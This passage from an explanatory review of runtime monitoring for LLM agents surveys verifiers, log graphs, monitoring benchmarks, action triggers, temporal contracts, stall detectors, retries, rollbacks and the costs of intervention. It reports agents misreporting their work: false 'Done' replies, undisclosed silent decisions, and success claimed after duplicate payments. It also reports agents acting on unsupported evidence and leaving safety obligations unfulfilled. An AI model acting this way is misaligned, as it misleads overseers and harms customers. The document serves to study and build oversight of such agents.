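where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the location of the source. Software then retrieves the source. If the claim states an exact value, code compares the two. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage fully supports it. The investigator can then propose a verdict, but a finaliser accepts it only if verified findings support it, much as StructAgent lets only its verifier commit progress.

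In one example, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. After a run of 51 events, the agent replied "Done—report updated". The saved report gave the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data in the trajectory showed $1,832.48, a mismatch that could be found only by comparing the two.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other verifiers on 100 personal-assistant runs, in which people had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria. Gandalf, a judge that can inspect the final state, scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

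A second test used 637 pairs of cases, each with a clean version and one with a planted change, such as a deleted tool call or an altered value. Sauron judged 97% of the changed versions correctly and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean ones. With the full trajectory added to its input, Gandalf judged 74% of the changed versions correctly, with 7% false alarms, and still did worse than chance at noticing writes that had silently failed to change the state. This adds to Advani's evidence that giving a judge the records doesn't ensure it compares them. It also shows that a model can do this comparison well when the surrounding software makes it cite a source for each finding.

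Most of Sauron's accuracy comes from access to the evidence. On a smaller set of 860 decisions, removing the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15. Turning off verification of individual findings lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. An operator with a limited budget should therefore give the judge access to both sources before paying for a second model to check its findings.

The main tests used runs from a single agent in a single field, with faults planted by the researchers. On TRAIL, an independent benchmark of 148 runs with naturally occurring errors, Sauron with the same model scored an F1 of 0.53 on one part and 0.68 on the other. Those scores were better than those of both alternatives tested, but far below its results on planted faults. On the software-engineering part, it identified both the location and the type of an error only 10% of the time.

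Better evidence doesn't resolve disagreements about what a criterion means. The researchers reviewed all 65 cases where Sauron disagreed with the human labels in the first test, and all but three were about how to read the criterion. For example, one criterion required the billing date "May 22, 2026", and Sauron rejected a report that gave the date as "May 22", although people had accepted it. Precise claims with named fields avoid many of these disagreements.

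When Sauron runs out of budget, it marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. An observer should instead return "unsupported", just as its world state separates "unknown" from "established false".

### Following a conclusion back to its sources

A person may need to review the claims that software can't settle. When a run is long, most of that work is finding the few records that matter. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that arranges the log as a graph, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work backwards.

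The bottom layer of the graph holds the raw records, which ordinary code extracts from the transcript. A model groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases such as inspection or validation. It also adds labelled links between the pieces, including "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow a "supports" link from a final claim to a plot, then to the script that made the plot and the data file it read.

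In one of two case studies, OpenAI's coding agent Codex added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed the tests, the agent examined how nearby functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed two runs and the behaviour each had covered, so a reviewer could see how much of the work the reported pass applied to.

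A model chooses the links, and a wrong "supports" link could make an unsupported claim look well founded. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the raw records one click away. They report no measurements of link accuracy or of the time reviewers save, so the two examples are the only evidence for the tool.

### Decisions the report leaves out

An agent can also mislead by saying nothing. If it quietly drops incomplete records from an analysis, its report may contain no false claim for the observer to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, created a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether models can spot such decisions in software projects and point to the evidence. It has three parts, with 100 examples each:

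- SpecGAP removes requirements from a task description. The monitor has to notice behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in a program without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only the part before the objection and has to identify the decision.

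The researchers also tested organising the evidence into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a session, the graph groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response. For a program, it groups conditions, operations and results. Fixed code builds the graph and links it back to the source, whereas LEDGER uses a model. The monitoring model then reads the parts of the graph relevant to the task.

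The table gives selected scores for eight models on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the score with the original material, then the score with the graph.

| Model | SilentSwap: changed code located | SilentSwap: change explained | FeedbackTrace: decision identified | FeedbackTrace: evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.530 → 0.570 |
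| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.540 → 0.580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.480 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.540 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.340 → 0.370 |
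| Kimi K3 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.510 → 0.570 |

The graph helped models find the changed code much more than it helped them understand the change. Location scores rose by 0.05 to 0.23, while explanation scores rose by at most 0.045. In the real sessions, even the best monitors found a relevant piece of evidence only 61% of the time. Most of the gains there were a few sessions out of 100, so the figures for any one model are uncertain, though the evidence score rose for all eight models. This score doesn't penalise a monitor for also citing irrelevant evidence.

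Relevant evidence was harder to find in long sessions. Without the graph, three of the models found it in an average of 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42.2% of the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by 10.8 percentage points, but the models still found no relevant evidence in nearly half of those sessions.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed because it reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when the review procedure was active. In the other four tasks, too, it disclosed the main problem only with the procedure active. These results are encouraging, but they cover only five selected cases.

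For agents with a narrow job, a simple rule can catch some important omissions. The observer lists every record with the outcome "failure" or "unknown" that no later record resolves, then checks whether the agent's closing message mentions each one. In the refund run, the only such record is the timeout in record 4, and the closing message leaves it out.

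## Writing triggers for risky actions and stalled work

Checking the refund agent's closing message can't stop the false confirmation email, because the customer already has it by then. To prevent the email, a trigger must run while the agent is still working. The simplest triggers compare one proposed call with a few entries in the world state. Others check the order of earlier calls, whether required actions are still missing, or the progress of the whole run, and some use patterns from many past runs.

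### Evidence before action

Some actions are justified only if the agent has first gathered specific evidence. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, give the example of an agent about to refund a charge, C2. The refund requires evidence that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund, and matches the requested amount. If the agent has looked up only another charge, C1, the refund is unsupported even if both charges are for $49.99, because a fact about C1 is not evidence about C2.

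Let R(a) be the set of facts that action a requires. Then

Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

A fact counts as established only if the task's instructions or an earlier tool reply show that it is true of the right entity in its current state. The test is whether the agent had grounds to act, so an unsupported refund fails even if it turns out to be correct.

An observer can run this test on its world state. The designer lists the entries that each risky call needs, and the trigger fires if any of them is not marked "established true". Suppose the shop requires two facts before a refund: the amount paid, and that nobody has already refunded the order. When the invented refund agent proposes its refund in record 3, the first fact is in the table but the second is not, so the trigger fires. A confirmation email requires that the payment service has accepted the refund. When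 the agent tries to send the email at 10:00:39, that entry is still unknown because of the timeout, so the trigger fires before the email goes out.

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench to measure how often agents act too early. It contains 656 invented cases in six fields, including customer service and healthcare. They tested five models, each in two harnesses. Each case had a list of required facts, hidden from the agent, and a program compared this list with what the agent had seen before it acted.

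In the cases that called for a single action, the agents acted before they had all the evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. Claude Opus 5 did so in 38.8% of these runs in its own harness, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45.8% in Codex. When the agents had all the evidence before acting, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness completed the case at least 93.2% of the time, and the tenth did so 83.3% of the time. Just before the action is therefore a good time for a trigger to fire.

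Another experiment suggests that agents don't reliably notice missing evidence. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs, and a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of them.

Agents can also give up too early. In cases where the right outcome was to do nothing, they stopped before finishing the required investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. Refusing a refund without looking up the charge is as unjustified as paying one without looking it up. The observer can apply the same test to refusals, using a separate list of required facts.

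Writing the lists takes the most work. Two annotators working independently agreed on whether a requirement was necessary in 93.36% of 813 judgments, so people seem to agree fairly well on what the lists should contain. But the cases were synthetic and had written policies, and a real shop's policies may be vaguer.

### Rules about order and history

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced an early language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule for money transfers can ask the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and added milliseconds of overhead. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged, 95.56% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

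An AgentSpec rule starts from one event and checks conditions at that point. Many requirements concern the order of several events, and a designer needs a convenient way to write them down. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, which uses temporal logic for this. A rule that allows refunds only after a policy check looks like this:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

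Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". In words, the agent either makes no refund until it has called the policy check or makes no refund at all. The second half covers runs that need no refund.

Software can turn the formula into a state machine with three states: "not checked", "checked" and "violated". A run starts in "not checked". A policy check moves it to "checked", where refunds are allowed. A refund call made in "not checked" would move the run to "violated", so ContrAgent blocks the call and tells the agent which step is missing.

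ContrAgent writes each rule as a contract with two parts, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do while the assumption holds, such as keeping every refund within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong, an operator can use the contract to tell whether the agent broke its guarantee or the policy service failed.

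The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven kinds of customer service. The tasks include both requests that the procedures permit and requests that they forbid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
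| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and more of it as the procedure got longer. Agents with the procedure in their prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks that had one or two constraints, but only 18% of those with ten or more. ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

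The test's design partly explains these scores, because the researchers derived the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring. The contracts did less well when the researchers replayed them over recorded runs from 23 models. False alarms stayed below 1% for 19 of the models, but the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 54.7%. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements that no contract covered.

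The refund rule above has a gap of this kind. Any earlier call to the policy check satisfies it, even if the check was for C1 and the agent then refunds C2, or if the check came back negative. ContrAgent has further conditions that test a call's arguments and results, but the designer has to remember to use them. A safer rule requires a positive result for the specific charge before the agent refunds it, so it tests both order and evidence.

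### Required actions that never happen

A rule can also require something to follow. "Every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation" becomes

G(refund → F confirmation)

where F means "eventually". While the run continues, nothing can violate this rule, because the agent might still send the confirmation at the next step. A trigger for a missing action therefore needs a deadline. ContrAgent uses the end of the session, when it reminds the agent of everything still pending and records a failure if the agent doesn't act. A designer can also set an earlier deadline by requiring a particular call as the agent's very next action.

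*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* is about omissions that make a run unsafe. It defines an obligation as a safety-critical action that the task requires and the agent has not performed, which is narrower than an item on the to-do list in the world state. In one real run, a coding agent had to add a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a program for managing backups. The agent changed the login code, the functional tests passed, and it stopped. It had done nothing forbidden, but it had never added a check on the server to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working after it should have expired.

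Such omissions were common in the study's coding runs. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol explain each failed safety test in runs that had passed their functional tests. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of all runs that passed functional tests left an obligation unfulfilled, and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. The exact split is uncertain because it depends partly on wording. For example, one could also describe the Rdiffweb failure as a forbidden action, adding a persistent login that never expires.

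Models struggle to spot what an agent has left undone. In one study, 14 models reviewed 240 finished runs, half of them with unfulfilled obligations, and listed what the agent had failed to do. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall, at 48.97%, and no model got the complete list right in more than 10.00% of cases. ObligationGuard, a specialist model trained for the same study on 40,000 synthetic examples, reached a recall of 57.52% and got the complete list right in 21.67% of cases.

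Models did worse when an obligation arose early in the run and when several were open at once. Ordinary software can handle both cases if someone has written the obligation down. In one of the synthetic training cases, for example, an agent decrypts a customer backup into a temporary file, which it must delete before another job on the same machine can read it. An observer could add "delete this file" to its list when the decryption command succeeds, and fire if the agent tries to finish with the item still open. For obligations that nobody foresaw, such as the Rdiffweb check, a model is probably the only option, and it will miss many of them.

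### Signs that work has stalled

An agent can follow every rule and still get nowhere. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe SupervisorAgent, which watches teams of agents for wasted effort. Calling a model after every step would cost too much, so a simple filter without a model decides when to call one. It looks for three things:

- **An explicit error**, such as a failed tool call or a crash in the agent's code.
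- **Inefficient behaviour**, such as paging down through a document again and again instead of searching it.
- **A very long tool result**, such as the raw code of a web page, which costs money to process and can distract the agent.

When the filter fires, a model reads the task and the recent steps and chooses a response. If the agent is repeating itself, the model can approve it, because some repetition is productive. For example, an agent that reads a contract page by page makes the same call 40 times and learns something from each.

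SupervisorAgent cut average token use on GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 tokens per task. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens. Accuracy stayed at 50.91%.

Detecting stalled work accounts for only part of this saving. When the researchers turned off the shortening of long results, the saving fell to 15.96%. Turning off error correction lowered accuracy to 47.88%, and turning off the guidance for inefficient behaviour lowered it to 48.48%. Both accuracy drops are so small that they could be noise.

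A trigger for stalled work is more reliable if it also checks whether anything has changed. The observer can count the steps since an entry in the world state last changed or an obligation last closed. If the task is to extract a contract's terms, reading a new page would reset the count, but running the same search for the fifth time would not. When counting, the observer should ignore the agent's reports of its progress, which were often wrong in Park and Choi's website experiment.

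### Patterns learned from past runs

A designer who doesn't know what a stalled run looks like can try to learn it from old logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of activities, such as "search, edit, search, execute", and then builds an automaton, a map of states and the moves between them. The state is the agent's most recent activity, so both searches in this example lead to the same state. The map records how often one activity followed another. It stays small, with 25 states for SWE-agent, which fixes bugs in software projects.

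A monitor can then compare a new run with the map as the run unfolds. Cho and colleagues built one for SWE-agent from two rules, one based on how much the run cycles and the other on how many different states it visits. It had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, and on average it fired after 32% of the run.

But 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%. The following counts per 1,000 runs follow from those percentages:

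| Monitor | Failing runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 805 of 843 | about 132 of 157 | 85.9% | 0.904 |
| Flags everything | 843 of 843 | 157 of 157 | 84.3% | 0.914 |

The learned monitor would have interrupted about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed. Compared with flagging every run, it lets about 25 more successful runs per 1,000 continue, along with 38 failing ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that its F1 score is also slightly lower than that of flagging every run.

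The map does contain some information about failure. Features computed from the map a quarter of the way through a run ranked failing SWE-agent runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.66. A classifier using such features from the whole run reached 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.941 on telecom customer service. The whole-run classifier is useful for choosing which finished runs to review, but its results come too late for a trigger.

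Precision and recall can't be judged without knowing what share of runs fail. The false-positive rate, here about 84%, doesn't depend on that share because it is calculated only from sound runs. A designer should therefore first decide how many sound runs a trigger may interrupt, then set its threshold to match.

### Setting a threshold as a bet

Raising the alarm after a fixed number of warning signs fails on long runs. If a warning sign appears in 20% of the steps of a sound run, the third one arrives after 15 steps on average, so an alarm set to go off at the third sign would eventually go off in nearly every long run.

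*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets at each step that a warning sign will appear. The method sets the odds so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the run is sound. Steady winnings are therefore evidence that the run is in trouble.

The method first learns what counts as a warning sign. It starts with simple tests, such as "the tool call failed" and "the agent has made this call before", and searches for combinations that are common in runs that needed help and rare in the others. One combination might require both of these tests to be true. This produces a short list that a person can read, and a warning sign is present whenever any combination on the list holds.

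Let Xₜ be 1 if a warning sign appears at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Let p₀ be the highest rate of warning signs expected in a sound run, and let λ be the size of the stake. The gambler's money E starts at 1 and changes at each step:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × exp(λXₜ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

The alarm sounds when Eₜ reaches 1/α, where α is the share of sound runs that the designer is willing to interrupt.

Take p₀ = 0.2, α = 0.1 and a stake for which exp(λ) = 4. The bottom of the fraction is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. A warning sign multiplies the money by 4/1.6 = 2.5, and a quiet step multiplies it by 1/1.6 = 0.625. In a sound run with warning signs in 20% of steps, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. The alarm sounds at $10. Here is an invented run:

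| Step | Warning sign | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.625 | $0.63 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.5 | $1.56 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.5 | $3.91 |
| 4 | No | 0.625 | $2.44 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.5 | $6.10 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.5 | $15.26 |

The alarm goes off at step 6. By a standard result about fair games, a gambler who starts with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 10% chance of reaching $10, however long the game lasts. The same result means that at most 10% of sound runs would set off the alarm, even if the observer checks after every step.

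This simple version needs the rate of warning signs in a sound run to stay at or below p₀. Chen and colleagues have to estimate that rate from past runs and allow a small share of sound runs to exceed it, so their full guarantee is looser than α alone. It also rests on several assumptions:

- Past and future sound runs are interchangeable, as are past and future failing ones. A new model, a new tool or a different kind of customer can break this.
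- The learned rules are stable, meaning that replacing one past run with another would not change them much.
- The designer chose the simple tests before looking at the data.
- The labels are right. Someone has to decide, for each past run, whether it needed an intervention.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 50 of an operator's 1,000 runs fail and the monitor interrupts 10% of the other 950. Even if it caught every failure, it would raise 95 false alarms and 50 real ones, so most alarms would be false.

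Another weakness is that a good start delays the alarm. After 20 quiet steps, the gambler in the example has less than a hundredth of a cent and would need 13 warning signs in a row to reach $10, compared with three from a fresh start. An agent that works well for an hour and then gets stuck could waste a lot of time before the alarm sounds. An operator could restart the bet at each new subtask, but every restart gives a sound run another chance to set off a false alarm, so the operator would have to divide α among the restarts.

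Chen and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Ministral 3 8B, fixing bugs from SWE-bench Lite. It saved 34.46% of the tokens with a false-positive rate of 13.64%, and what they call output precision rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. The false-positive and precision figures fit a test of 120 runs in which 22 would have succeeded. The monitor would then have stopped 3 of those 22 runs and 29 of the 98 failing ones. If that reading is correct, the monitor caught about 30% of failures, and the true false-positive rate could be from about 5% to 33%. The monitor looks useful for saving money on an agent that usually fails, but much less useful for catching most failures.

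### Signs of a bad trigger

A trigger that fires on almost every run doesn't help find the bad ones, even if it is correct each time. ContrAgent checked recorded customer-service runs against three written policies, all of which forbid an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97% to 99% of the runs that ended with the right result. With the rule included, the model completed none of the tasks without a violation in all four attempts. With the rule left out, the share of tasks that met this standard rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. An operator can still log violations of a rule like this but shouldn't let them interrupt runs, and should perhaps ask why the policy contains the rule.

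A trigger may never fire because the failure it is meant to detect is rare, or because the trigger is broken. A common cause of a broken trigger is a renamed tool. If "refund" becomes "issue_refund", a rule about "refund" no longer matches anything. Another cause is a condition that can never hold. ContrAgent checks for this before a run by testing whether each contract's assumption is possible. The quickest way to test any trigger is to replay a log with one deliberate violation and see whether the trigger fires.

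Some triggers work only with one tool's wording. A rule that searches replies for "timed out" will miss "No reply within 30 seconds", which is what the refund agent's gateway recorded. Such a trigger typically works well for one tool but fails to fire for another that does the same job, or its firing rate changes suddenly after a software update. The opposite error also occurs, as when an early version of SafeActBench's evaluator rejected four runs with valid evidence because it mishandled dates.

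Triggers should not depend on how each tool words its replies. A small piece of code for each tool can convert its replies into the log's standard outcomes of success, failure and unknown, and the triggers can use only those. When the payment service changes its error messages, an engineer then only has to update that code, instead of every trigger that mentions a refund.

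## Choosing what happens when a trigger fires

Suppose a trigger has fired because the refund agent is about to send an email confirming a refund that the payment service may not have accepted. The observer could write a note in the log, stop the email or call in a member of staff. The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the agent's next action, but also on how well the agent handles an interruption.

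### From a log entry to a handover

The table lists the responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Record the trigger and let the run continue | Someone who reads the log | The possible harm is small, or the trigger is new |
| Ask the agent for evidence | A tool that can supply the evidence | The claim lacks support but could well be true |
| Give the agent the specific discrepancy | A record that conflicts with the claim | The agent can still fix the problem |
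| Block the action | A gateway that every such call passes through | The action is hard to undo and its grounds are missing |
| Roll back | A saved earlier state and a way to reverse each outside effect | The harm has happened and is reversible |
| Hand over to a person | Staff with access to the records, and a default if nobody answers | The action is irreversible and the evidence can't settle the matter |

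When the observer asks for evidence, it should accept only a new tool result, not more text from the agent.

Blocking an action can be safer than warning the agent about it, because the agent can still send a blocked email a minute later but can't recall one it has sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by how far they can be undone. Actions that only read need no undoing, and a reversible action, such as saving a draft, has an inverse that restores the earlier state. A refund is only partly reversible, because the shop can charge the customer again but the customer will see both transactions. A sensible default is to warn the agent about reversible actions and block irreversible ones until the required facts are established.

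A handover needs a rule for what happens if nobody replies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows one response to lead to another, so a postponed action that waits too long can end in a rollback. For the refund email, the obvious default is to leave it unsent. The person who takes over should see the blocked call and the relevant log records as well as the agent's summary.

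### Reading back before a retry

After the timeout, resending the refund request is safe only if the first request has failed for good or the payment service can recognise a repeat. Many services do this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service acts only once. The request number R-58 could serve as the key if the shop's payment service supports idempotency keys.

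*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for when a retry is justified. Either an idempotency key must guarantee that a repeat has no second effect, or the evidence must prove that the original attempt has ended, had no effect and can't take effect later. A reply of "not found" isn't enough proof, because the request may still be in transit or the service's records may be out of date.

The observer should therefore block the confirmation email and query the payment service about R-58. In the invented run, the service replies with a final refusal, so a new refund can't pay the customer twice. The observer passes the reply to the agent, which can look for the reason and try again under a new number, since a service that stores results by key might answer a repeat of R-58 with the same refusal. If the service had accepted R-58, the observer would have allowed the email.

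A read-back can't settle every case, because a request may still be in transit when the agent checks. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that sometimes timed out, and kept a hidden ledger of what each request had done. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once checked first and duplicated the request in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in transit, their check found nothing, so they sent it again, duplicating it in 56% of episodes. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated something.

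Li also proves that better checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when the original request never arrives, which requires resending the request within that time. If the original is instead slow and arrives after twenty minutes, the agent sees exactly the same things in the first ten, so it still resends the request and the customer gets two payments.

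Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode worked less well than idempotency keys. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The rest came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

Ordinary software should therefore attach the key. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 40 of 40 cases. When the prompt also showed an invalid "candidate recovery key", it used the valid key in only 10 cases and the invalid one in 11. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes.

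*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. If the software recomputed the key for a later retry, the rounded time might have changed, and the service would treat the retry as a new request. Storing the key with the first attempt and reusing it is safer.

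Some services make repeated requests harmless without a key, as Li's simulated billing service does for refunds. If the shop's service offers no such protection and has no record of R-58, the observer should keep the email blocked and hand the case to a person.

### What a rollback can undo

An agent's context can always be rolled back by deleting the later text. Rolling back the world requires a list of everything the agent has changed since the saved state, with an action to reverse each change. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

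A partial rollback can cause new harm. If the observer restores the refund agent to a point before a successful refund, the agent loses its record of the payment and may make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such double payments. The agent may also word the second request slightly differently, so the service treats it as new.

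The log and the world state must therefore survive any rollback, and the restored agent needs a record of what has already happened. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. According to Li, it treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from its log. The refund agent would then reuse the payment service's earlier reply instead of sending another request.

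### When interrupting a run does more harm than good

An intervention can spoil a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a condition for when the risk is worth taking. Imagine running the same tasks with and without interventions. Let p be the share of runs that fail without them, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of the successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

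Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention helps when Δ is positive:

p·r > (1 − p)·d

p·r + p·d > d

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention spoils successes at the same rate as it rescues failures, it helps only when more than half of all runs would fail without it.

In one experiment, an agent using the small model Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 questions correctly without interventions. Interventions corrected 7 of the 42 failures and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures. The share of failures corrected, r, was therefore 0.17, and the share of successes lost, d, was 0.19. At those rates, interventions raise the score only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time, which is the break-even failure rate. This agent failed 42% of the time, and its score fell by four points.

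An observer can reduce the damage by interrupting only some runs. Let q be the trigger's recall and f its false-positive rate, and let r and d now apply only to the runs it flags. The change becomes

Δ = p·q·r − (1 − p)·f·d

This version is not in the paper. It is an extension by simple arithmetic, and the following numbers are invented. Take p = 0.2, r = d = 0.3, q = 0.8 and f = 0.1:

- Interrupting only flagged runs: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.024, a gain of 2.4 points.
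- Interrupting every run: 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.18, a loss of 18 points.

If the false-positive rate rose to 0.2, the gain would disappear, which is why the trigger's threshold matters so much.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail, then used it to test interventions. The critic scored an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They tested each response at two settings of the critic's confidence on HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (general research) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table gives success rates.

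| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
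| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Interventions raised success only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, and the largest gain was 2.8 points. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

The critic's high AUROC didn't prevent this, because AUROC doesn't show how many sound runs a detector flags at a given threshold. On 78 of the 100 questions in the example, the critic used all three of the interventions it was allowed per question. The agent had failed only 42 questions without help, so it had answered at least 36 of those 78 correctly on its own.

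The interventions were also badly timed. On HotPotQA, every success they turned into a failure was a run where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. For example, one question asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in the film "Scream 2". The agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic's warning led it to search, the search triggered another warning, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Interventions raised the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered from 3.3% to 46.1%.

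The agent learned from the warning only that a model predicted failure, not what was wrong. Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 49% when it was interrupted at random steps as often as the critic interrupted it, and 51% when the critic chose the steps at its normal threshold. The interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the harm.

Better prediction would have helped only a little. The researchers estimate that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0. Running tasks twice could suit an agent that answers questions, but not one that issues refunds, because an operator can't issue a refund twice to compare the results.

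The condition p > d/(r+d) follows from arithmetic in any matched comparison, so its agreement with these results isn't evidence for it. An operator's ability to estimate r and d in advance does need testing. On ALFWorld, a pilot of 50 tasks correctly predicted a gain, but so few runs succeeded without help that its estimate of d is uncertain.

The paper's pooled rates for each model are also unreliable. According to those rates, interventions across HotPotQA and GAIA turned 58 of GLM-4.7's failing runs into successes and 13 of its successful runs into failures. That would be a large gain, but the table shows no gain.

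### Errors that agents fix without help

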